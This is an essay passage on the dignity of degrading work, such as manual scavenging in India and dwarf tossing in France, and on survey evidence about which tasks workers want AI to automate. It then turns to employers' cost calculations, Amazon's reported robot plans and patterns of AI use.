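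A case in Tamil Nadu shows the role of caste more clearly. A petitioner alleges that prisons there disproportionately make prisoners from oppressed communities clean toilets and do manual scavenging, and the Madras High Court has asked the authorities to respond (Sajeev, 2026, *Plea Alleges Prisoners From Oppressed Community Made To Do Manual Scavenging*). The Supreme Court had already struck down the caste-based division of prison labour in 2024. All the prisoners use the toilets and most could clean them, so a fair rota would be easy to arrange. If the allegation is true, better brushes and gloves would not fix the main wrong, which is that the prisons choose people for this work by caste.

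The task itself probably contributes least to the indignity. Parents change nappies and surgeons operate on bowels without anyone thinking less of them. Climbing into a tank of sewage would disgust almost anybody, but disgust at a task doesn't have to become contempt for the person who does it.

Some advocates want to improve the job as well as remove people from it. Jha's *Delhi HC seeks response from State, DJB on PIL* describes a petition for permanent posts for sewer workers, 10 million rupees for a death and a government job for one of the dead worker's dependants. Those demands fit research cited by Nakajima and colleagues, in which dignity at work depends on autonomy, relations with colleagues and the quality of supervision. A permanent employee can also refuse an unsafe order more easily than a casual labourer.

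People who leave the work need another income. Human Rights Watch reported in 2014 that households often paid women who cleaned latrines partly in leftover food, and that some who gave up the work struggled to find other work. According to PIB, people could apply to the government's rehabilitation programme for training, health insurance and help with self-employment, including sanitation projects costing up to 1.5 million rupees. This list of available help does not show what people earned afterwards. The government's reply in July 2026 contained no timetable for identifying workers again or rehabilitating them.

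India's Supreme Court recognised the same problem in a case about bonded labour, in which people have to work to pay off a debt. Nath (2026) wrote in *Surendra Manjhi vs Union Of India* that people the state has freed may have to return to the same conditions if they don't get money and rehabilitation. The argument also applies to sewer workers, because a ban or a robot can take away their income on the first day and a loan or a training course may take months to replace it.

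### Dignity as a limit on consent

The legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword distinguish dignity as constraint, which limits what people may agree to, from dignity as empowerment, which protects their right to choose. *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* similarly treats Wackenheim's case as a conflict between dignity-based and agency-based views of human rights.

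The idea of dignity as a constraint owes much to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that anything with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent, while a person has a dignity that has none. He also held that people must never treat humanity, in themselves or anyone else, merely as a means. Frydman's claim that dignity is not for sale closely resembles Kant's view. Most people accept some limit of this kind, since few would enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery.

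It is less clear that Wackenheim's job crossed that limit. He could leave, he had safety equipment and he pursued his own ambitions through the work, so he could argue that he was not merely a means to the customers' fun. The claim that payment made it worse is also odd, because without the wage he would have suffered the same treatment and gained less. The constraint view is most convincing about what the customers were buying, because they could have thrown a sandbag but wanted to throw a person with dwarfism.

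By that test, cleaning a sewer is not degrading in itself, because the customer wants a clear drain and would be just as happy for a machine to clear it. Automation can therefore be a remedy for sewer work. It could not have been one for Wackenheim's work, because his audience was paying to see something done to a person.

### Dignity as respect for choice

If dignity means the ability to direct one's own life, the ban took away some of Wackenheim's. He had compared the job with unemployment and preferred the job. A defender of the ban might answer that this preference was adaptive, formed because discrimination had left him few options, but banning the best of those options did nothing about the discrimination. Wackenheim's remark about the police pointed to a better response, removing the barriers that kept people with dwarfism out of other jobs.

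The state can respect people's choices without accepting everything a desperate person agrees to. A Dalit labourer may agree to enter a septic tank because the contractor offers no equipment and nobody else offers work. The 2013 Act punishes those who employ people this way, which is more consistent with respect for the workers than punishing them would be. But the workers still lose a day's pay if no safer job follows. On this view, the state should make sure that a worker can refuse to enter the tank and still eat, and then take the worker's choice seriously, whether that might be to operate a suction truck or to leave sewage work altogether.

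Respect for choice doesn't easily answer Frydman's argument about other people with dwarfism. One person's choice can reinforce a stigma that others have to live with, and their choices need protecting too. Respect for choice alone can't settle whether Wackenheim's livelihood should outweigh their standing, but it would at least require evidence of how the shows affected them and some effort to replace his income.

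### Sharing the work

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, asked in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) how a society should share out hard and dirty work. He called this work a "negative good", something that has to be distributed even though hardly anyone wants it. If the same people always get it, he argued, the others will not treat them as equals, so he thought everyone should do some of it, at least partially and symbolically. He cited Gandhi, who cleaned the latrines of his ashram and required his followers to do so too, as a protest against untouchability. Walzer also admired a cooperative of San Francisco refuse collectors who owned their company, and concluded from their example that people can do dirty work with pride when they control it and earn a decent living.

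Jan Kandiyali defends a similar proposal in "Sharing Burdensome Work" (2023), for work that society needs but that places considerable burdens on whoever does it. He argues that sharing this work would distribute the burdens more equally and help people appreciate each other's contributions. Two objections are that specialists do most work better than people who take an occasional turn, and that compulsory turns restrict people's freedom to choose their occupation. Both objections are weaker for simple tasks that take little time, such as cleaning one's own office, than for work that needs months of training.

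Sharing the work would have made no sense for Wackenheim's job, because society did not need it done and the show depended on picking out people with dwarfism. But in the Tamil Nadu prisons, a rota would directly remedy the alleged caste assignment. Outside prison, people can at least stop leaving all of their waste to somebody else. India's Supreme Court said in August 2026 that treating solid waste as a problem for sanitation workers alone is neither legally correct nor practically sustainable (Hindustan Times, *Not just sanitation workers; every citizen has to maintain cleanliness*, 2026). The judge Sudhanshu Dhulia said that every Indian carries excrement on their head as long as manual scavenging continues (Bakshi, *Every Indian Carrying Shit On Their Head*, 2026). His statement puts the shame back on the public, which, on Hughes's account, had passed it to the workers.

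Sewer work is harder to share. Having citizens take turns going down would end the caste monopoly, but it would also expose untrained people to gas that kills experienced workers. The case for using a machine is therefore much stronger for work inside the sewer than for the rest of the job. Someone still has to operate the robot, wash it and take away what it brings up, and those tasks are safe enough to share or to turn into well-paid jobs open to every caste. If contractors give them only to Dalits on casual wages, the work will be safer but still assigned by caste.

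## Which tasks do workers say they want automated?

Few of the people who have called other people's work unfit for people, from Oscar Wilde to the roboticists of the last forty years, asked the workers first. Several research groups have now asked them, mostly about office tasks and AI. The fullest of these surveys is *Future of Work with AI Agents* by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025). They collected ratings from 1,500 American workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations to learn which tasks workers would hand over to an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out multi-step work by itself.

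### Rating one's own tasks

Participants began with a short spoken interview about their work. They then saw tasks that the O*NET database lists for their occupation, and rated only those they had done before. For each task, they rated how much they would worry about losing their job if AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed it, leaving salary aside. They then answered the main question, which began, "If an AI system can do this task for you completely ..." The answers ranged from 1 (not at all) through 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately) and 4 (a lot) to 5 (entirely).

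Shao and colleagues call this rating automation desire. They averaged it for each task and counted any average above 3 as favourable, which meant workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks. Strong views were rare, with 7.1% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. Workers did not necessarily reject automation for the other 53.9%, because the scale has no neutral point and an average of 2.8, for example, is close to "moderately".

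| Occupation | Task | Average desire |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | Schedule appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Emergency dispatchers | Keep files on emergency calls | 4.67 |
| Payroll clerks | Correct earlier mistakes in people's pay | 4.60 |
| Librarians | Classify and catalogue books and other materials | 1.67 |
| Editors | Write stories, articles and newsletters | 1.60 |
| Ticket agents | Trace customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

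Record-keeping and scheduling dominate the top of the ranking. At the bottom are some tasks that sound tedious to an outsider but that workers wanted to keep, such as cataloguing books and, for graphic designers, keying information into a computer for a page layout (1.67). Workers in the arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks. One of them wanted AI to make the workflow less "tedious and arduous", but added "No content creation."

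Across all the tasks, workers wanted automation less when they enjoyed the task (a correlation of −0.28) or feared for their job (−0.22). Both correlations were weak, so many workers wanted to keep tasks they disliked or give up tasks they enjoyed.

Workers who gave a rating of 3 or more could choose reasons from a list of six. In 69.4% of these responses, they said automation would free their time for higher-value work. They called the task repetitive or tedious in 46.6%, expected better quality in the same share, and called the task stressful or mentally draining in 25.5%. Only the complaints about tedium and stress resemble a claim that the task is unfit for people. A tax preparer who wants to stop scheduling appointments would rather be doing tax returns, and she probably isn't saying that nobody should have to schedule appointments.

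The questionnaire had no question about the reasons for low ratings, but the interviews suggest some. When Shao and colleagues asked participants how they imagined using AI, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs and 16% thought it lacked human qualities that the work needs. More accurate and reliable AI could address the most common objection.

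### How much help, and could AI give it?

Shao and colleagues also wanted to know about arrangements between doing a task alone and giving it up. They devised a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

- H1: the AI agent does the whole task alone.
- H2: it needs minimal human input to do its best.
- H3: person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
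- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

On the five-level scale of human involvement, H1 and H2 count as automation and H3 to H5 count as augmentation. Equal partnership (H3) was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5, the highest level of human involvement. A panel of 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks, and workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the panel did on 47.5% of them.

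Shao and colleagues interpret this gap as a preference for more human agency than the technology requires. Their question doesn't quite support that, because it asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who wants to be rid of a task but expects AI to do it badly should answer H4. Some of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about what AI can do.

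The experts also rated how well existing AI could do each task. Combining their ratings with the workers' automation desire gives four zones.

| | High AI capability | Low AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| High worker desire | Automation "Green Light" Zone: 43.1% of tasks | R&D Opportunity Zone: 12.7% |
| Low worker desire | Automation "Red Light" Zone: 31.6% | Low Priority Zone: 12.6% |

The two zones in the top row contain 55.8% of tasks, well above the 46.1% that workers favoured automating. The zones evidently use a looser cut-off for desire, which counts about 80 more tasks as wanted. The workers' answers don't show which cut-off is right.

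The capability ratings date from early 2025, and AI agents have since become more capable, so many tasks in the right-hand column now belong in the left. As AI improves, both the green and red zones grow. If AI could do all 844 tasks, only the workers' wishes would determine each task's zone, and by the same cut-off about 56% would be green and 44% red.

The desire ratings don't depend directly on what AI can do, since a worker who enjoys writing articles doesn't enjoy it less because a program can write them. But the ratings may change as people use AI more. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that fear of losing one's job rises with weekly hours of AI use and is concentrated among people who use it for the core of their work, such as programming. Workers who have only tried AI on emails may not yet know how they will feel about it doing their main work.

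### Pointless tasks and fulfilling ones

David Graeber, an anthropologist, argued that many people hold "bullshit jobs" that they themselves consider pointless. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, applied his idea to single tasks. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer tasks they knew well, which produced 620 ratings. Workers said how far they agreed with five statements about each task:

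- It feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if they stopped doing it.
- It does not contribute to their organisation's goals.
- They would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field.
- They do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the answers into a single pointlessness score. They then asked about desire for automation, using Shao and colleagues' question. Desire rose by 0.39 points on the five-point scale for each standard deviation of pointlessness (the typical distance of a score from the average). The model accounted for which task people were rating, so the result means that workers who found a task more pointless than others who rated the same task also wanted more of it automated. However, someone fed up with their employer might call any task pointless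 and want it automated, and the study did not include pay or how the organisation treats its staff.

Workers can find some tasks in their job more pointless than others. The same nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, and recording patients' medical information and vital signs as less so. Those records may still matter a lot to whoever treats the patient next. Ghia and colleagues accept that a task can feel meaningless and still serve a purpose, such as accountability, and they suggest that AI could do such tasks. If a task really is pointless, the obvious remedy is to stop doing it, because automating a report that nobody reads relieves its writer but leaves the organisation still producing it.

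In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked instead what people would miss if AI took over a task. Their 289 respondents were American adults who had used AI, not a sample of workers. Each considered nine of 45 situations, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of the task they would want AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, or about "a moderate amount", compared with 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

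Respondents also said how worried they would be that automation would make their life less exciting or fulfilling. After allowing for other differences, each step up in worry went with a reliable but small fall of 0.08 points in the automation they wanted. Each step up in trust in the AI went with a rise of 0.47 points, about six times as much, and each step up in expected savings of money went with a rise of 0.07 points. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated. This seems to conflict with Hartley and colleagues' finding about fear, but both may be true, since a person can find AI useful and alarming at once.

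In a quarter of the written answers that Wheeler and colleagues could classify, people wanted AI both to carry out the task and to work alongside them. One respondent wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes", a preference that a single rating of automation desire cannot capture.

### Rating other people's jobs

Researchers surveyed the general public about robots long before anyone asked workers about AI agents. In *Beyond Dirty, Dangerous and Dull*, Takayama, Ju and Nass (2008) recruited 250 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Each respondent saw 28 of 812 occupations and said whether robots or people would be more capable of the work, and which they would be more comfortable with if both were equally capable. Respondents preferred robots for jobs that require memory, sharp perception and service to others, and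 people for jobs that require artistry, evaluation, judgement and diplomacy. Neither the hazards nor the routineness of a job predicted a preference for robots. One analysis gave some support to the roboticists' slogan that robots should do dirty, dangerous and dull work, because respondents preferred to keep people in jobs with good working conditions.

These results are weak, however. All the job characteristics together explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings, and each respondent was paid five cents for the whole questionnaire. The wording of the answer scale mattered more than any feature of the jobs. Its midpoint read "both robots and people" for half the respondents and "either robots or people" for the other half, and those who saw "both" were more favorable to robots.

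Ju and Takayama (2011), in *Should Robots or People Do These Jobs?*, added 134 robotics experts and compared them with 258 non-experts. The wording effect now went the other way, with respondents friendlier to robots described as replacing people. The researchers could not explain this but wondered whether the economic climate had changed attitudes. The experts were slightly keener than the non-experts on robots doing human jobs, yet they preferred people for jobs in cramped spaces and awkward positions, which roboticists usually propose to automate. Both groups tended to say that robots could but should not do certain jobs, some comfortable and some hazardous. For the hazardous jobs, Ju and Takayama suggest that people felt an urge "to protect robots from hazards". But the models again explained little of the variation in answers, about 10% at best, so chance may be a better explanation.

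Friis and Riley's *Performance or Principle* (2025), a much larger study of AI, had 2,357 American adults rate a selection from 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Majorities supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was, and 58% when asked to imagine AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Much of the resistance therefore depended on how well people thought AI would perform.

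Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it works. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, quote one of the seven statements on the scale: "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Scores ran from 1 to 7, and Friis and Riley classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if its average was above the midpoint of 4 by more than sampling error could explain. About 12% of occupations met this test. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists clergy at 5.91, childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64, compared with 2.17 for file clerks.

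The averages do not show how firmly each person holds their opinion. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers four uses of AI, most participants were not opposed, but most of those who were said that proof of its benefits would not change their minds. The rise from 30% to 58% is compatible with this finding if the people who changed their minds had doubts but did not object in principle. However, respondents were predicting how they would react to a hypothetical machine, and people who accept an AI clerk in a questionnaire may object when one replaces their neighbour.

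The public's answers are no substitute for the workers', because respondents to these surveys mostly imagine being the robot or AI's customer, patient or parishioner. Friis and Riley also asked respondents whether they would feel betrayed to find AI in use in the job. That is a fair question about what people owe one another, but the answers don't show whether childcare is good for the people who do it. A childcare worker with a bad back might welcome a machine for some of the lifting and cleaning, even if parents regard her occupation as sacred.

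Rating whole occupations also doesn't show what workers want to keep. The public considers it acceptable to replace data entry keyers, but the keyers in Shao and colleagues' survey strongly wanted AI to store completed documents (4.33) and log finished work (4.25), tasks they could hand over and still have a job. Downes and colleagues found similar distinctions among academics and communications professionals asked about their own use of AI. One academic was happy to get key points for a lecture from AI but not the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution."

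Friis and Riley found that occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and to employ more White workers and more women. If policy followed public feeling, workers in low-status clerical jobs would get less protection than better-paid professionals, regardless of what the clerical workers wanted.

### Whose answers, and about which work?

The workers' surveys leave out most of the tasks that people have called unfit in the past. O*NET contains 18,796 task statements. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to remove occupations that don't mainly involve computers and tasks that nobody could finish on one. They also dropped rare tasks and those with incomplete data, which left 2,131, or 11%. The filter makes sense for a study of software agents, but it excludes felling trees, scrubbing floors and unblocking drains, so the 46.1% can't support a claim that workers want robots to take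 over physical work.

The participants were also unusual. Shao and colleagues recruited 1,678 people, including 1,060 from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, and 184 from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The rest came through LinkedIn and flyers. The full group resembled the American workforce in its mix of industries but was younger. Ghia and colleagues also used Prolific, as did Wheeler and colleagues for part of their sample. In Wheeler's survey, 62% of respondents had a positive view of AI. People who work online in their spare time may be more comfortable with software than their colleagues are.

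A larger problem is that the averages hide how much workers disagree about the same task. After allowing for workers' age, income, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, Shao and colleagues estimated that differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the remaining variation in desire for automation. Two people rating the same task therefore disagreed almost as much as two people rating different tasks.

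With enough raters, an average could still separate the tasks reliably. But the researchers collected 7,016 ratings in all, at most about eight per task on average. Their estimates put the variance between tasks at 0.066 and the variance within a task at 1.254, so the share of the differences between task averages that reflects the tasks themselves is roughly:

0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.30

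The other 70% depends on who happened to rate each task. This affects the top and bottom of the ranking most, because a few unusual raters can put a task there. Only ten tax preparers took part, so the perfect score for scheduling appointments reflects the wishes of at most ten people. The finding that workers in the arts are reluctant to automate their tasks is more reliable because it rests on many more ratings.

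Shao and colleagues checked their results on 238 tasks where raters mostly agreed and leaned clearly one way. Differences between those tasks explained 40% of the variation in ratings, and the share of tasks in each of the four zones changed little. The stable shares are mildly reassuring about the zones, but the higher agreement was to be expected because the researchers had picked the tasks partly for agreement.

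Disagreement among workers also affects how an employer should use an average rating. If half the librarians in a department love cataloguing and half hate it, the average rating will be about 3, and automating the task for everyone would take it from the people who love it. Letting each librarian decide whether to use the software would suit both groups, provided that nobody is penalized for declining.

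Workers may also be less than candid in their answers. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some might hold back because they fear surveillance or losing their jobs. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations and offered a chance of a longer contract, depending on an evaluator's feedback. The workers followed the AI's advice less often when the evaluator could see them relying on it, and their work got worse. Almog studied behaviour, not opinions, but an employer who asks staff which of their tasks a machine could take over should expect similar caution.

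### Who keeps the time and the wages?

Suppose a payroll clerk spends one day a week correcting earlier pay errors, and an AI system takes over that task. She might get a four-day week at the same pay, a day for more interesting work, or a pay cut of a fifth. In an office with five such clerks, one might lose their job. The same clerk could reasonably rate her desire for automation at 5 if she expected the four-day week and 1 if she expected to lose her job. Shao and colleagues asked participants to think about job loss before they answered, but did not tell them which outcome to assume.

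The six reasons workers could choose for wanting a task automated included "higher-value work", better quality and higher output, but not shorter hours or higher pay. The option "higher-value work" is based on the hopeful assumption that the worker will keep the job and get something better to do. It also leaves unclear whether the worker or the employer gets the value.

Money appears to change workers' answers. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. Amazon sponsored the survey, though the researchers say they designed it independently. In the United States, the share of workers who expected new technology to improve their safety and comfort was 30 percentage points higher than the share who expected it to worsen them. For pay, the share expecting improvement was 1 point lower than the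 share expecting decline, and for job security it was 5 points lower. Many American workers thus expected automation to make their work more comfortable without expecting to earn more from it.

Armstrong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants read about an imaginary technology called Alpha. One group read only that their employer would give it to them. A second group also read that they could give input on how best to use it, and a third that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. The bonus improved people's view of the technology, while the promise of input had no significant effect. Workers may still care about having a say, since a bonus is a definite gain, whereas a promise of input may remind them of suggestions that their managers ignored.

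The experiment suggests a better way to ask workers about automation. Researchers could describe the same task several times, with the worker keeping the saved hours, keeping the pay, or losing both, and see how the ratings change. They could also offer alternatives to a machine, such as more staff, a fairer rota or dropping the task. If a worker still chose the machine, that would be much stronger evidence that she wanted the task automated.

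## What decides which tasks AI companies and employers automate?

A payroll clerk may want a task automated, but her employer usually decides whether to buy the machine. Norbert Wiener expected industrialists to install machines wherever they saw a quick profit. If he was right, workers' dislike of a task affects the decision only when it costs the employer money.

### The employer's calculation

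An employer gains by automating a task when the machine costs less than the labour it replaces. Machine costs include buying or renting the machine, maintaining it, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Labour costs include wages, recruitment, training and insurance.

Suppose a firm needs 1,000 hours a year of unpleasant work, at $18 an hour, and 1,000 hours a year of enjoyable work, at $70 an hour. For $25,000 a year, it can get a system that does either one as well as a person.

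| | Unpleasant work | Enjoyable work |
|---|---|---|
| Wages replaced | $18,000 | $70,000 |
| Cost of the system | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Result of automating | Loses $7,000 | Saves $45,000 |

The firm automates only the enjoyable work. At 1,000 hours a year, the system pays for itself only if the labour it replaces costs more than $25 an hour. In this example, a system for the enjoyable work could cost more than two and a half times as much and still save money, so the firm could still gain from automating that work even if, as is often the case, it is harder to automate.

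AI often needs a person to check it, which changes the sums but still favours automating well-paid work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional tasks that they built at OpenAI, estimated the savings when an expert asks the AI for a piece of work, reviews it, and does the job herself if no attempt is good enough. With a single attempt, the expected cost is:

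AI fee + cost of the review + chance of failure × cost of doing the task by hand

The tasks took experts seven hours on average. Suppose reviewing the AI's work takes one hour, and half the time the AI fails and the worker has to redo the task by hand. At $70 an hour, a task costs $490 by hand and $315 with AI ($70 for the review plus an average of $245 for redoing failed work), a saving of $175 before the AI fee. At $18 an hour, the saving is $45. Both savings are about 36% of the cost by hand, but the fee and setup costs are the same in dollars at either wage, so they can easily use up the smaller saving.

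### When unpleasant work becomes expensive

In the example, unpleasantness would matter if it pushed the wage above $25 or made people keep quitting. If the firm had to replace two extra workers a year, at $4,000 each for recruitment and training, the work would cost $26,000 and the machine would save $1,000.

Both effects, like extra pay for dangerous work, depend on workers having other job options. People with few options accept low wages for bad work and seldom quit, so their employers have the least to gain from automating it. If employers consider only cost, this work may be among the last to be automated, even though the people doing it have the strongest claim to relief.

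A labour shortage can make a machine worthwhile even when wages are low. If a hotel can't find cleaners and has to close rooms, it will compare the cost of a robot with the lost bookings, not a cleaner's wage. But if raising pay to $22 an hour would attract enough cleaners, that is cheaper than buying a $25,000 machine.

In the United States, many employers' premiums for injury insurance rise with their past claims, so a task that regularly hurts people becomes more expensive to do by hand. The added cost reflects only injuries that workers report and insurers pay for, which leaves out many of the injuries missing from official statistics.

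Regulation can have a larger effect. If Indian officials enforced the safety rules for entering sewers, sending a man down would often cost more than hiring a suction truck. Regulation can also protect enjoyable work, for example by requiring a licensed professional to make a decision that software could make.

Tedium costs employers money in fewer ways. Insurers don't usually pay claims for boredom, and the European rule on monotonous work sets no limit on it. Employers will notice tedium mainly if people quit, miss work or make mistakes, and a worker who can't afford to quit may endure it for years without costing the employer anything extra.

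### Amazon's internal plans

Employers seldom publish such calculations, but in October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal strategy documents from Amazon. According to Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025), robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027, and would save about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. Amazon reportedly aims to automate 75% of its operations. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots* adds that the company expects to save $12.6 billion in labour costs between 2025 and 2027.

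News reports differ on whether the robots would replace current workers or future hires. Chain Store Age's *Amazon reportedly plans to replace 600,000 workers with robots* suggests that Amazon could cut its American workforce of about 1.2 million roughly in half. People Matters' *Amazon plans to deploy robots to automate 600,000 human roles* describes the robots as mainly a way to meet rising demand without adding staff, which would leave the workforce about as large as it is. The second account better fits the figure for avoided hires. If it is right, most of the people who lose a job to the robots will never know it, because Amazon would have hired them later.

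Amazon has often publicly presented its warehouse robots as a way to spare staff heavy and repetitive work. One leaked memo suggested that the public might accept the robots more readily if the company called them "cobots", short for "collaborative robots", Chain Store Age reports. According to People Matters, Amazon also planned to build an image as a "good corporate citizen" through community engagement. Engineers use "cobot" for a robot that can work safely beside people, so the word may be accurate for some of Amazon's machines, but public acceptance is a reason to use it even for machines that don't fit that definition.

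Amazon's reported targets are for hires, costs and the share of operations automated, and none is for removing painful or tedious tasks. This doesn't prove that the public account is false, because a robot that saves 30 cents can also spare a worker a back injury. Amazon also told the newspaper that the documents do not show its whole hiring strategy, and the journalists may have left out passages on safety. To test the public account, one would have to look for a robot that ended a painful task without saving any money.

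### Do AI start-ups build what workers want?

Shao and colleagues compared their survey of workers' wishes with the products of companies backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor. In April 2025 they collected descriptions of 5,156 companies. They used a language model to pick out 1,723 that worked on AI, and then to judge which of the survey's 844 tasks were done by the intended users of each company's product. A company could match several tasks, and 41.0% of all matches fell in the two zones where workers had little desire for automation.

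Those two zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so about 44% of the matches would have fallen there if start-ups had chosen tasks at random. The number of companies per task also did not differ significantly between the zones. The start-ups therefore look roughly indifferent to what workers want. Shao and colleagues treat the result as a serious mismatch, but indifference is less alarming than a preference for automating work that people like.

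The matches clustered by occupation. The five occupations with the most matches were computer systems managers, programmers, systems engineers, software testers and business intelligence analysts. High pay may explain this, or founders may build for the work they know. The count also doesn't distinguish products that help workers, such as programmers, from products meant to replace them.

Shao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 1,222 research papers about AI agents and found that the papers leaned towards tasks that workers wanted automated but AI could not yet do. However, the result is weak evidence of which work AI researchers hoped to automate, because the model matched 1,169 of the papers to a single task, in which computer scientists apply their expertise to create or use new technology. Almost any paper on AI agents fits that description.

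### What people and companies use AI for

The survey team also looked at use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of its use in December 2024 and January 2025. That seems very low for about a tenth of the 104 occupations surveyed, but some of them may employ few people. A payroll clerk may also want automation but have no use for a chatbot that cannot open the firm's payroll system. People mostly decided for themselves when to use Claude.ai, so the figure reflects the interests of early users more than the decisions of employers.

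Anthropic's *Economic Index* later examined data closer to what employers choose: use of Claude through the interface that lets companies build it into their own software. It found automation patterns in 77% of these business uses, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Companies used Claude more for coding and for office and administrative tasks, while people on Claude.ai used it more for writing and education. Workers in Shao and colleagues' survey were keen to give up record-keeping and scheduling, and many writers and editors wanted to keep writing. By that comparison, business use matches workers' wishes somewhat better than the 1.26% suggests.

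Coding is harder to classify, because many programmers like it. Companies have also gone furthest in automating it. In the survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, more than 90% of organisations used AI to help with coding, and 86% used AI agents to write code for live products. Anthropic sells such agents, so the survey may overstate how common they are, but its results are consistent with the concentration of start-ups in software.

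Tasks from the lower-paid half of jobs, such as telemarketing and clerical work, make up a smaller share of work-related Claude use on nights and weekends than during office hours (Anthropic, 2026). The share of better-paid tasks rises, even when the researchers leave out computing occupations. Professionals may be working late, or people may be using Claude for projects they enjoy. Either way, heavy use of AI for a task is poor evidence that people want to stop doing it.

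Workers who can choose which tasks to automate seem to take tedium into account. In a study republished by OwnYourAI, Anthropic interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers. They often gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, though some missed doing the work by hand. These are well-paid people at the company that makes Claude, and a telemarketer whose employer buys an AI system is unlikely to get the same choice.

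Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that economists conducted at 58 companies that use Claude, and it distinguishes top-down automation from bottom-up experimentation by staff. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. As at Amazon, the people who lose out are then mostly would-be applicants, who are not included in a survey of current workers. A clerk might happily give up the dull part of her job even though someone else might have wanted it as a first job.

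### Does AI threaten the enjoyable tasks?

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tasks most exposed to AI are the ones workers find meaningful. They measured exposure with an index that matches AI patents to tasks in the O*NET database, and counted tasks scoring in the top quarter as exposed. They then surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks, using 33 questions such as how happy a task would make them and how much freedom they had in doing it.

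Since 171 tasks cover only a small part of the economy, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate 10,131 tasks as a worker in each occupation would. They compared 3,179 exposed computer tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between occupations and sectors.

Tasks more exposed to AI and tasks less exposed to it differed on seven of the 33 questions. The more exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, which contradicts the common expectation that AI will take the routine work and leave people the interesting parts. The less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection.

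The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ranjit and colleagues treated differences of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale as meaningful, though they report that differences within particular sectors were often much larger. When they repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, all of the seven differences remained except the one for creativity, so that finding depends on GPT-4o's ratings of how creative tasks are.

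GPT-4o's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.10 points on average, only slightly more than workers' ratings differed from each other. Adding its ratings to the workers' raised the statistical measure of agreement by 0.108. But adding them still raised agreement by 0.079 after the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the right tasks. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from adding steady ratings, whether or not they described the task. The findings on happiness and freedom are more trustworthy because the human ratings also support them.

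Patents are also an imperfect guide to what employers will automate, because they record what inventors have tried to protect, and a company may never sell the invention. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) draw on an analysis of 24,758 AI patents from about a decade to conclude that inventors favour replacing people over helping them. They blame this partly on short-term incentives to cut labour costs. Much of their evidence is that the patents concern tasks that people do alone, many of them predictable, and such tasks suit automation. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show what each inventor intended. A patent for software that reads heart scans, for example, could lead to a product that replaces a specialist or one that assists her.

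The same analysis found that few patents cover collaborative tasks, which suggests a less sinister explanation for Ranjit and colleagues' result. If AI is worst at work that depends on being in a room with other people, the exposed tasks will mostly be those that people do alone at a screen, where they often have more freedom. Enjoyable work could then be more exposed without anyone targeting it, though this makes little difference to a designer who loses the part of her job she liked.

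### Choices before the employer buys anything

Before an employer compares prices, AI developers have already made decisions that affect which tasks a machine can do cheaply. Few of these decisions look like judgements about what work people should do.

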